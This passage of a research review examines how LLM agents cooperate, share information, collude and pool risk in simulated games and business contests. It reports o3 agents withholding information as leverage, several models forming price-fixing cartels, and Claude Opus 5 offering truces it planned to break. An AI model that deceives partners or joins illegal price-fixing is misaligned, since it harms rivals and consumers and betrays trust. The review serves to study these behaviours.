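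An agent earned $10,000 for each task it submitted. Sending information was free and the sender kept its own copy, so agents gained nothing by withholding it. This makes the game easier than a social dilemma. The prompt also told every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. The researchers took the maximum to be about 204 tasks, the number completed by a simple script that requested every missing piece, sent whatever others asked for and submitted immediately.

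A group can fall short of this because its members withhold information or because they are bad at requesting it and submitting their tasks. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program made all the requests and the models only had to respond. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully and the models only had to ask and submit. The last two columns of the table show how much output changed, relative to the ordinary game, when the researchers paid agents for sharing or gave them explicit instructions.

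| Model | Ordinary game (% of maximum) | Program requests (%) | Program sends (%) | Sharing bonus | Explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | +1% | +2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | −5% | +6% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | +20% | +25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | +47% | +78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | +75% | +99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | +10% | +21% |
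| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | +191% | +83% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | +20% | +64% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum score when the program did the sending, and 15 per cent when its agents had to do it themselves. o3 could clearly do the work, so its low score in the ordinary game came mostly from its agents not sharing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at requesting and submitting.

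The agents' private notes support this reading of o3. About 39 per cent of o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. Waiting to receive before giving can protect an agent from exploitation in a social dilemma, but this game carried no such risk, and ten agents that all waited for one another finished few tasks. The notes may be rationalisations, as the researchers concede, but they match what o3 did.

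The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share is weaker. It answered about 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game. When the program took over the requests, o3-mini's score fell from 50 to 17 per cent, although better requests should not have lowered it. The program asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, and so many requests may have confused o3-mini or changed how it treated them. The low score in that version is therefore not good evidence of unwillingness.

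The operator paid the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece it shared, which nearly tripled o3's output, from 17 to about 49 per cent of the maximum. A task is worth $10,000 and needs four pieces, so if an agent gets all four from others, the operator pays $4,000 in bonuses. Yadav and colleagues describe the bonus as a small incentive of 10 per cent of a task's value, which is the figure for a single piece. The money also came from outside the group.

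The explicit instructions told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks immediately. The researchers argue that bonuses help models that are unwilling to cooperate, while instructions help models that are unable to carry it out. They class GPT-5-mini as unwilling, but its output rose more with instructions than with the bonus. Some of these models may have withheld information because nobody had told them plainly that cooperating meant sending it, which a developer can fix with clearer instructions instead of bonuses.

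The data do not show that more capable models cooperate less, although the paper's title suggests it. General capability had almost no correlation with output across the eight models, but eight is too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. All eight models date from 2025, and no run mixed models from different developers.

### Price agreements with no enforcer

Price-fixing, unlike free sharing, is a social dilemma for the sellers. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested 13 models from 2025 and earlier in simulated auctions, where each agent's only goal was to maximise its profit. Three buyers and three sellers traded over eight rounds. Each seller stated the lowest price it would accept, each buyer stated the highest it would pay, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint. The agents could choose to message each other, and the prompt did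 not mention coordination.

Sellers used the messages to agree on minimum prices and, in some games, to take turns winning the best trade. The LLM o3 read the records and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. It was 71 per cent for DeepSeek R1, 51 per cent for o3 itself and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

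These scores reflect attempts to collude more than successful collusion. The experiment did not measure how long the pacts lasted or how often sellers broke them. Some probably held for a while, since a Claude Sonnet 4 seller told the others that together they had raised the trading price from 66 to 83. Taking turns may help a pact survive because a seller that undercuts the others in one round risks losing its turn in a later one, although this threat disappears in the eighth round.

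When the experimenters blocked messages between sellers, some sellers made deals with buyers instead. One Claude Opus 4 seller repeated the same arrangement with a buyer six times, in which the seller asked 40 and the buyer bid 64 so that they traded at 52. The judge scored this 9 out of 10. Buyers and sellers normally agree on prices in a market, so a deal of this kind resembles a cartel only if it shuts out rivals unfairly. This makes the scores for those games harder to interpret than the scores for agreements among sellers.

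Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business, has run longer contests. In its Vending-Bench Arena, each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, competes with the other models for customers and can email its rivals. In the July 2026 contest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the Japanese aggregator TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because each used a human pseudonym.

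Three AI agents, each running a drinks machine, were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed. In TechCrunch's account, which Reece (2026) quotes on his blog, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. To see the incentive, suppose 300 customers each buy one bottle. If the three machines share the customers equally at $2.15, each makes a profit of $65. If all the customers go to the cheapest machine, a seller at $2.14 makes $192 and the other two make nothing.

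Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which cites a post by Andon Labs. Without the number of truces each model made, these counts do not show how reliable each one was, because a model that makes more truces has more chances to break one.

The news site Dagens describes reasoning logs in which Opus 5 offered truces that it already planned to break, in order to drain its rivals' cash. If so, the truces were deceptive from the start rather than coalitions that failed under temptation, and larger gains from cooperating would have made Opus 5 keep its word only if they exceeded what it expected to gain from betrayal. TechRepublic adds that Opus 5 at one point recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels,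 and later proposed similar schemes anyway.

It is unclear whether Opus 5 earned more by breaking truces. TechFeed reports that Sol won the contest with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Dagens names Opus 5 the winner with an average of $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to a separate test in which each model runs a machine without competing models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* likewise describes that test as a single agent's business, scored as an average of five runs. The gap between Sol and Opus 5 in the contest is small, and these balances don't show what Opus 5 would have earned by keeping its agreements.

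Andon Labs' earlier tests show how quickly such behaviour changes between models. In May, the company's *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors had. In June, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* covered five contests in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. A month later, OpenAI's newer model, Sol, proposed the $2.15 floor. Each contest had different competitors, so the opponents may partly explain the change.

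The agents in the July contest could also write to a simulated management, which never intervened. Dagens reports that Opus 5's rivals sent management many emails demanding enforcement, fines or disqualification. These emails are weak evidence that agents who suffer from defection want a central monitor. Complaining took almost no effort and might have removed a competitor, so the rivals may have wanted penalties only for Opus 5. If management had applied competition law, it would have had reason to fine the rivals too, for agreeing to the price floor.

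## Will AI agents share risk?

Risk pools, like price-fixing agreements, may have no outside authority to enforce them. A pool without one lasts only as long as its lucky members would rather contribute than leave.

### When a risk pool enforces itself

The pools that Barr studied in Zimbabwe lasted one round, so a winner who left had no later insurance to lose. In a pool that continues, the others can expel a member that refuses to pay, and it then bears every later loss alone. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without commitment*, modelled this with two self-interested households that face independent incomes and have no means of enforcing a contract. Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, give a condition for a lucky member to pay, which we can rearrange as

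u(h) − u(h − t) ≤ (δ ÷ (1 − δ)) × (v − a)

The left side is the utility that a member with the high income *h* gives up by paying the transfer *t*. On the right, *v* is the member's average utility per round inside the pool, and *a* is its average utility per round alone. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to this one. If δ is the probability of another round, δ ÷ (1 − δ) is the expected number of further rounds.

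Suppose two agents each independently earn either 16 or 4 in every round, with equal probability. An agent's utility is the square root of what it has after any transfer, so an extra unit is worth more to a poor agent than to a rich one. The agents agree to split their combined income equally.

| Incomes | Chance | Each has after sharing | Utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
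| 16 and 4 | 1/2 | 10 | 3.162 |
| 4 and 4 | 1/4 | 4 | 2 |

Sharing raises average utility from 3 to about 3.081. When only one agent is lucky, it gives up 6 and its utility drops from 4 to 3.162, a loss of about 0.838. Each later round in the pool yields on average only 0.081 more utility than a round alone, so the agent must expect more than ten further rounds to make up for the loss. If expulsion is the only penalty, the agent will therefore share only if its discount factor is at least about 0.912.

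Less patient agents can still share part of their income. Under Genicot and Ray's formula, the agents in this example can sustain some transfer whenever the discount factor is above 0.8. At 0.844, the lucky agent will pay about 2 units instead of 6, and the pair gets nearly 60 per cent of the benefit of full sharing.

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, add a direct penalty for breaking the agreement, such as a reprimand from the village council. A central monitor's fine works in the same way, adding the defector's lost utility to the right side of the condition. If every defector is fined, a fine worth 0.4 in utility, about 3 units for an agent that has just earned 16, lowers the required discount factor from 0.912 to 0.844. Agents that could sustain a transfer of only 2 by themselves can then sustain the full 6. If the monitor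 catches only half of all defectors, the expected fine is worth 0.2 in utility and the required discount factor rises to about 0.887. Fining every defector 6 units removes the temptation entirely, because a defector then loses as much as it would have transferred.

A fine also helps when everyone knows which round is the last. Expulsion is no threat in that round, so without a fine agents have no reason to contribute then, and cooperation unravels back through every earlier round, as it does in a public goods game. With a fine, an agent will contribute something even in the last round, so the unravelling does not start.

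Ligon and colleagues also show that a pool works better if transfers depend on its history, so that a member that pays today receives more later. Villagers do this with informal loans whose repayment they may delay or forgive. In data from three Indian villages, their model explained how households' consumption responded to changes in income, but not how it was distributed between richer and poorer households. LLM agents would need a record of past transfers in their prompts to make such transfers.

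### Members who leave together

The condition above considers one defector at a time. Genicot and Ray point out that several lucky members can refuse to pay and continue as a smaller pool. They lose less than a lone defector would, because they still insure one another. Their threat to leave is credible only if the smaller pool would be stable on its own.

In one example, ten people each earn 3 with a probability of 0.4 and 2 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.83. If people can leave only one at a time, a pool of all ten can achieve 85 per cent of the benefit of perfect insurance. If they can leave together, no pool of more than three survives, and the best arrangement is three pools of three with one person left out, which achieves 34 per cent. More risk can make pools smaller, because it gives pairs a stronger reason to insure each other and so makes breaking away from a larger pool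 more attractive. To preserve a large pool, a monitor therefore has to fine every member of a breakaway group.

*Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) proves that risk-averse participants who can make fixed cash payments to one another can always divide the risks so that no subgroup can profitably reject the division. The participants judge the division before anyone knows who will suffer a loss, whereas members in Genicot and Ray's model can leave after seeing who was lucky. This more optimistic result is therefore relevant to AI agents only if something holds them to the agreement once the losses are known.

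### Do LLM agents respond to the stakes?

All these predictions assume that an agent compares the cost of paying with what it stands to lose. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether LLM agents make such comparisons in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must together reach a target or each member risks losing what it kept. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 into a pool and then sees what the others paid. The group needs 120 units in total, an equal share of 20 per player. If *x* is what a player has paid and *p* the probability of a catastrophe, its expected payoff is

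- 40 − x if the pool reaches 120
- (1 − p) × (40 − x) if it does not

Nobody gets the payments back. The catastrophe strikes all six players or none, so they share the cost of preventing a loss but cannot insure one another against it.

Reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if the risk is above one half. Players keep 20 units on average if they reach the target. If they all pay nothing, they keep an average of 36 at a risk of 10 per cent and 4 at a risk of 90 per cent. If nobody else pays, a self-interested player also has reason to pay nothing at any risk below certainty, because it cannot reach the target of 120 alone.

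Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models, each from a different developer. In the basic experiment, six copies of one model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels from 0% to 100%. The payments in the next table are averages per player, and the last two columns cover all risk levels.

| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at 10% and 90% risk | Games reaching the target | Best possible payoff lost |
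|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100% | 80% |

Every model except Grok 4.20 contributed roughly the equal share at every positive risk level. Their average contributions at risks below and above 50 per cent differed by at most 0.2 units. People respond much more strongly to risk. In the original human experiment (Milinski et al., 2008), half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90 per cent and none did at 10 per cent.

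Success rates do not show how much players kept or how close failed groups came to the target. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game, but Grok 4.20 kept paying after that and ended with an average of 5 units, compared with 20 for Gemini. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups fell just short. Each player had 22 units before the last round. Paying 2 more would have guaranteed everyone 20, while not paying left them with an average of 2.2 when the risk of losing everything was 90 per cent.

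### Separating a default from a response

A model that behaves the same at every risk level above zero is not necessarily ignoring the stakes. A very risk-averse player might give up half its money to avoid even a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. For a less risk-averse player, with the square-root utility of the earlier example, reaching the target is worthwhile only when the risk is at least about 29 per cent.

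Huynh and colleagues therefore looked at two situations in which no attitude to risk can justify paying. One is a game with no risk, where a payment makes the player poorer and helps nobody. The other is any point in a game when further payments can't change the outcome, because the pool is already full or the group can no longer fill it. They use "default" to mean the roughly constant amount a model pays under a fixed prompt, a term that describes the model's behaviour and not its reasoning.

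All five models except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed when the risk was zero. Two models also contributed after the outcome was settled. When one model played with five scripted partners that never contributed, the target was usually out of reach after six rounds. After that point, Qwen3-235B still contributed about 12 of the 16 units it could and Grok 4.20 about 11, while the other three models contributed almost nothing. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some contributions to a pool that was already full.

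The zero-risk result depends heavily on the prompt. In the basic prompt, the pool was a "climate account" and the group "must" reach the target, but the player was never given a goal. An agent that paid at zero risk may have been following that instruction. In one variant, the researchers replaced the loaded words with neutral ones. In another, they kept the neutral words and also told the agent that it was in a paid experiment and that only its own final cash mattered.

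| Model | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, own cash only | 10% risk, own cash only | 90% risk, own cash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording changed little, but stating the goal nearly eliminated zero-risk payments by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These models can therefore identify a pointless payment when told the goal. They still paid as much at a risk of 10 per cent as at 90 per cent. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its payment from a low amount to the equal share as the risk rose. The researchers tested just one wording of the goal and did not try telling agents to maximise the group's payoff, so we cannot tell whether any clear goal would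 have had the same effect at zero risk.

Lack of knowledge does not explain the flat pattern either. In separate queries, the researchers asked whether a player would earn more on average by contributing the equal share and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their payments under the basic prompt barely changed.

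Not all of these payments should be called cooperation. At a risk of 10 per cent, a group that reaches the target gives up 120 units to avoid an expected loss of 24. At zero risk there is no social dilemma, because paying benefits nobody. When the risk is above one half, paying by default works well, and Gemini's groups did better than the human groups at a risk of 90 per cent. But the payments look the same at low and high risk, so a high success rate among copies of one model doesn't show that an agent is weighing the group's interests against its own. Equal sharing also doesn't extend to every game, since LLM agents tend to defect in the one-shot games of the 2026 benchmark *CoopEval*.

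An agent that pays by default, whatever the stakes, might stay in a risk pool even when the condition for self-enforcement fails. Its operator would then be relying on a default that one sentence in the prompt can change. A fine would also have little effect on such an agent, so a monitor could appear effective when the agents would have paid anyway.

### When different models share the cost

The default behaviours of different models can combine badly. Five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players with one Qwen3-235B player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Gemini paid exactly its share and left no margin for a missed payment. When these groups entered the last round needing one equal share from every player, Qwen3-235B paid nothing in 92 per cent of cases. Players that overpay can cover the shortfall, and one Grok 4.20 player was enough for five Qwen3-235B players to reach the target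 in most games.

Players also free-rode on generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna paid an average of only 10.5 units when it played with five Grok 4.20 partners. The models therefore respond to their partners. In games with scripted partners that paid a fixed amount, partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in payments by every model except Grok 4.20, while the level of risk explained at most 5 per cent, even counting its interaction with partner type.

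Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to simulate a population in which agents copy models that earn more. When six agents formed a single group, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, because an agent that pays less than its partners ends up with more than they do, even if its missed payment makes the whole group fail. At a risk of 90 per cent, the models selected by imitation reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for models chosen at random. When groups of six formed at random from a population of 30, imitation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because Qwen3-235B's earnings in failed groups were now compared with earnings in successful groups elsewhere.

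Willis and colleagues found that larger groups can also do worse. In their version of the dilemma, each player either pays 1 unit or keeps it, and everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group pays. They simulated 512 users, who could copy a more successful user's model and general instruction, which was either selfish or collective. Selfish instructions came to dominate in the larger groups, which ended with low total payoffs. In a group of 64, paying benefits a player only if exactly 31 others pay. This result is compatible with that of Huynh and colleagues, who enlarged the population but kept groups at six, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups.

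### Leaving a shared fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, studied a different temptation to leave. Fifty investors hold equal shares in a fund, and 30 of them can choose to redeem early for a payment of 1. To pay each of them, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the extra cost. If *W* investors redeem, each one that stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

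where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. At θ = 0.6, an investor that stays gets 1.2 if nobody redeems but only about 0.79 if the other 29 do, and it breaks even at 20 redemptions. This is a coordination problem more than a social dilemma, because staying is the best choice if enough others stay. For θ between 0.5 and a little over three quarters, it can be reasonable either for everyone to stay or for everyone to leave.

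The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that updates its estimate of what each action earns after every round. These investors trained for 500,000 rounds in each of 25 runs. The second was DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which was given the payoff formula and told to maximise its return. It made a single decision with no training in the game.

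The Q-learning investors and the 30 copies of R1 all left when the fund was weak and stayed when it was strong. In between, the Q-learning investors all switched from leaving to staying at about θ = 0.56, while the copies of R1 split despite having identical prompts. Some wrote that they expected the others to settle on the outcome best for everyone, and stayed. Others left because they expected the rest to choose safety, treated the others' decisions as a coin toss, or tried to limit the worst case. Running all members of a pool on one model therefore does not guarantee that they will stay or leave together.

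The researchers next replaced the certain return of 2θ with a gamble that returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average unchanged. R1's decisions hardly changed, but the Q-learning investors left far more often and switched to staying only at about θ = 0.85. Each default lowered their estimate for staying by a tenth, while their estimate for leaving remained near the safe return of 1. Once staying looked worse, they rarely tried it again, so they had little chance to correct the estimate. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

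In another version, each investor received only a noisy private signal of θ. R1's investors then followed a common rule, redeeming if their signal fell below a threshold close to the one theory predicts. Anand and colleagues read the earlier disagreement as evidence that R1 was not just retrieving known solutions. The agreement under noisy signals is weaker evidence of this, because R1 identified the textbook theory of such games in some of its reasoning. The LLM results also come from one model, with three rounds of queries per condition.

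R1 adjusted to the stakes much more than most models did in the collective-risk dilemma. It had an explicit goal, a formula and time to reason, while two of the models Huynh and colleagues tested were versions without a reasoning mode. Their results when models were given a goal suggest that a goal alone is often not enough to make models adjust to the stakes.

R1 is indifferent to risk, and an agent that cares only about its average income gains nothing from pooling losses. If utility equalled income in the two-agent example, sharing would leave the average at 10 and the lucky agent would still have to pay 6, so without a fine it would not pay, however patient it was. An LLM agent told to maximise its return has a reason to pool losses only if a bad round does extra damage, for example by bankrupting it.

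### Pools that compete with insurance

Agents might also buy insurance from an outside company. *Strategic competition in informal risk sharing mechanism versus collective index insurance* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) models 50 risk-averse individuals who each face a 20 per cent chance of disaster. They can join an informal pool, buy insurance or do neither, and they tend to copy those who do better. Pool members pay in 10 per cent of their wealth, and those hit by disaster divide the fund. If nobody in the pool is hit, the members get their money back.

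The company offers index insurance, which pays out when a measurement such as rainfall crosses a set level. Nobody has to assess individual losses, but a disaster can strike without triggering a payment, a risk called basis risk. Buyers also contribute 5 per cent of their wealth to a reserve for such cases.

| Wealth lost in a disaster | Chance of a disaster without payment | Choice that prevails |
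|---|---|---|
| 20% | Any level tested | Neither |
| 50% | Any level tested | Informal pool |
| 80% | 0.1% | Index insurance |
| 80% | 3% | Pool or insurance, depending on initial choices |
| 80% | 10% | Informal pool |

Wang and colleagues attribute the first row to people's ability to bear small losses alone. The fixed contribution is another possible explanation. If all 40 members of a group join the pool and the expected eight suffer a disaster, each of the eight receives half of one person's initial wealth. This exactly covers a 50 per cent loss, so everyone ends with 90 per cent of their initial wealth. After a 20 per cent loss, the victims end with 120 per cent and the others with 90, a wider gap than if nobody had pooled. After an 80 per cent loss, the victims end with 60 per cent. Part of the pool's success at medium losses therefore comes from a contribution that happens to match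 them, and a pool that adjusted its contributions might do better at the other two levels.

The model also leaves out the decision central to self-enforcement, which is whether to keep an agreement to pay after a good round. Members pay before they know who will be lucky, and nobody can refuse to hand over the fund afterwards. The model can therefore indicate when agents might prefer a pool to insurance, but not whether they would keep such an agreement.

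### The missing experiment

Searches found no AI version of the Zimbabwean experiment, in which agents could form risk pools under different enforcers. The closest studies cover only parts of the question. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), simulated firms run by LLMs bought much more insurance than firms that followed fixed rules (82 per cent coverage compared with 41), and fewer went bankrupt. The comparison varied how the firms made decisions but not how agreements were enforced. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) had pairs of agents make risky decisions together, but without a common pool or an agreement they could break. The agents moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people do, but showed little of the mutual adjustment found in human pairs.

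A researcher could build the missing experiment from the two-agent example. Each agent's score would be the square root of its income, which gives it a reason to avoid risk, and the game would have a 0.88 chance of continuing after each round. A lucky agent would either pay 6 or leave the pool for good. An agent that weighs the stakes should leave if expulsion is the only penalty, but pay if a monitor adds a guaranteed fine worth 0.4 points and it expects its partner to keep paying too. An agent with a fixed default would behave the same way under both rules. In a control game, both agents would earn 16 every round, so a payment of 6 could not serve as insurance.

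## Which partners do AI agents choose?

The villagers in Zimbabwe chose whom to pool risk with, and family and religion influenced their choices. Few experiments let AI agents choose their partners. Researchers usually assign the partners and then measure how well the agent treats them, such as how many points it gives them or how readily it believes them. Neither measure shows whom the agent would have chosen. An agent may share money fairly with any partner but still avoid some of them when it can choose. It may also accept a partner's answer to a science question without trusting that partner to keep an agreement.

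### Why similarity can make cooperation rational

Two AI agents can resemble each other more closely than any two people, because they may run on the same model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about similarity changes how agents treat each other. Their main game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Both get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 3. Defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory because it earns one point more whatever the other player does.

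The calculation changes if the other player is likely to make the same decision. Suppose it makes the agent's own choice with probability *s*, and otherwise cooperates with some fixed probability *q*. The agent's average payoffs are then

- 2s + (1 − s) × 2q if it cooperates
- s + (1 − s) × (1 + 2q) if it defects

The first exceeds the second by 2s − 1, whatever *q* is, so cooperating earns more on average when the similarity is above one half. At 60 per cent, the advantage is 0.2 points.

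Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way. Evidential decision theory allows it, because the agent's own choice is evidence of what a similar player will do. Causal decision theory counts only a choice's effects. Cooperating does not cause the other player to cooperate, so an agent that follows this theory defects even against an exact copy of itself. The dispute has had little practical importance for people, who rarely meet anyone whose decisions match theirs so closely.

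Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They also told the models that each player should maximise its own points. They sampled each model ten times at each similarity level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of cases at 80 per cent similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. Its argument at 100 per cent was that defecting was the best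 choice for both players, so two identical reasoners would both defect.

The models may have switched later than 50 per cent because they interpreted the score differently. If a partner that does not copy the agent always does the opposite, then at a score of s, cooperating earns 2s points and defecting earns 3 − 2s, so cooperating earns more only above 75 per cent. At 80 per cent, cooperating earns 1.6 points and defecting earns 1.4, the same figures that appear in one of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers. Gemini switched sharply at about 50 per cent when it could reason at greater length.

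The models also responded to the size of the payoff. When the researchers raised the value of mutual cooperation from 2 points to 5 or 10, the theoretical threshold fell to 20 or 10 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10 to 30 per cent. The reasons the models gave, as classified by another LLM, mostly concerned their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players, so their cooperation was based more on calculation than on loyalty.

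The effect was weaker in a three-player public goods game, which Kundu and colleagues tested on five models. Each player could contribute one unit, which returned half a unit to each player. Only Gemini cooperated at high rates, starting at 60 per cent similarity. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated in more than 42 per cent of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether. The researchers note that at 50 per cent similarity, both other players follow the agent's example only a quarter of the time.

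That cannot explain the drop for an agent that maximises its average payoff. Contributing costs it half a unit, and each of the two others that follows its example gives half a unit back. The expected return is *s*, so the threshold is still one half. The models may have treated anything short of full cooperation as a failure, or the calculation may have been harder for them. Either would be a problem for coalitions, which usually have more than two members.

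A false similarity score can also mislead an agent. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at high scores even when the prompt said that the score came from dice rolls or coin tosses. Models can also overrate their similarity to one another. On a difficult exam, their answers had little in common, and they earned an average of 1.02 points when the similarity score reflected this. When they rated their similarity themselves after reading each other's answers and reasoning, they reported high similarity and earned 1.62. High ratings help when both agents respond by cooperating. But an agent that trusts a high score and cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini gets nothing, because GPT-5.4 mini defects at every score.

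### Playing against oneself

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) gave models a name for their opponent instead of a score. Two models played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with 10 points each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B. The prompt described the opponent either as another AI agent or, falsely, as the same model as the player. It also included an instruction to put either collective welfare or the player's own payoff first, or no such instruction. The researchers ran 100 games for each combination, then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts.

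The table shows how much the average contribution changed when a model thought it was playing against itself.

| Model | Both collective, first wording | Both selfish, first wording | Both collective, second wording | Both selfish, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
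| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

With the first wording, facing itself made a model contribute less when both players had collective instructions and more when both had selfish ones. (One passage reports a decrease for selfish pairs, but the paper's table and conclusion give an increase.) With the second wording, the changes were all below one point, and two of the four selfish players contributed less.

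The increase among selfish players fits the similarity argument. If the opponent matches every contribution, a player gets back 1.6 points for each point contributed, and some models noted that the two players had similar reasoning capabilities. But the argument doesn't explain why collective players contributed less. They may have grown suspicious because the first version restated the rules and the opponent's name before every round. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 counted the reminders and took them as a sign of competition. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of the models already differed by two or three points in the first round.

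Long and Teplica also had four real copies of each model play together. Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew it was playing with copies of itself, whereas it had contributed less with a supposed copy in the two-player game. GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly. Knowing another player's model also doesn't tell an agent what instructions that player has, and a copy with selfish instructions can be a poor partner. Telling agents that they share a model is therefore an unreliable way to make them cooperate.

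### Arbitrary groups

People favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, which psychologists call the minimal group effect. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether LLM agents do the same, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the basic design, eight agents belonged to two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and recorded what it and its partners gave and received. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with or without this history and with or without visible group labels.

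The agent had to give away all ten points in one version of the task and could keep some or all of them in the other. Favouritism is the number of points the agent gave to its own group minus the number it gave to the other group. In the table, the label effect is the favouritism that a label produces without any history, and the history effect is what ten rounds of play add to it.

| Model | Label effect, giving is free | Label effect, giving is costly | History effect, giving is free | History effect, giving is costly |
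|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When agents lost nothing by giving points, a label alone made most models favour their own group heavily, so history could have little further effect. When agents could keep the points, the label had less effect and history became more important. Chen concludes that earlier studies, in which agents lost nothing by giving, exaggerated the effect of labels.

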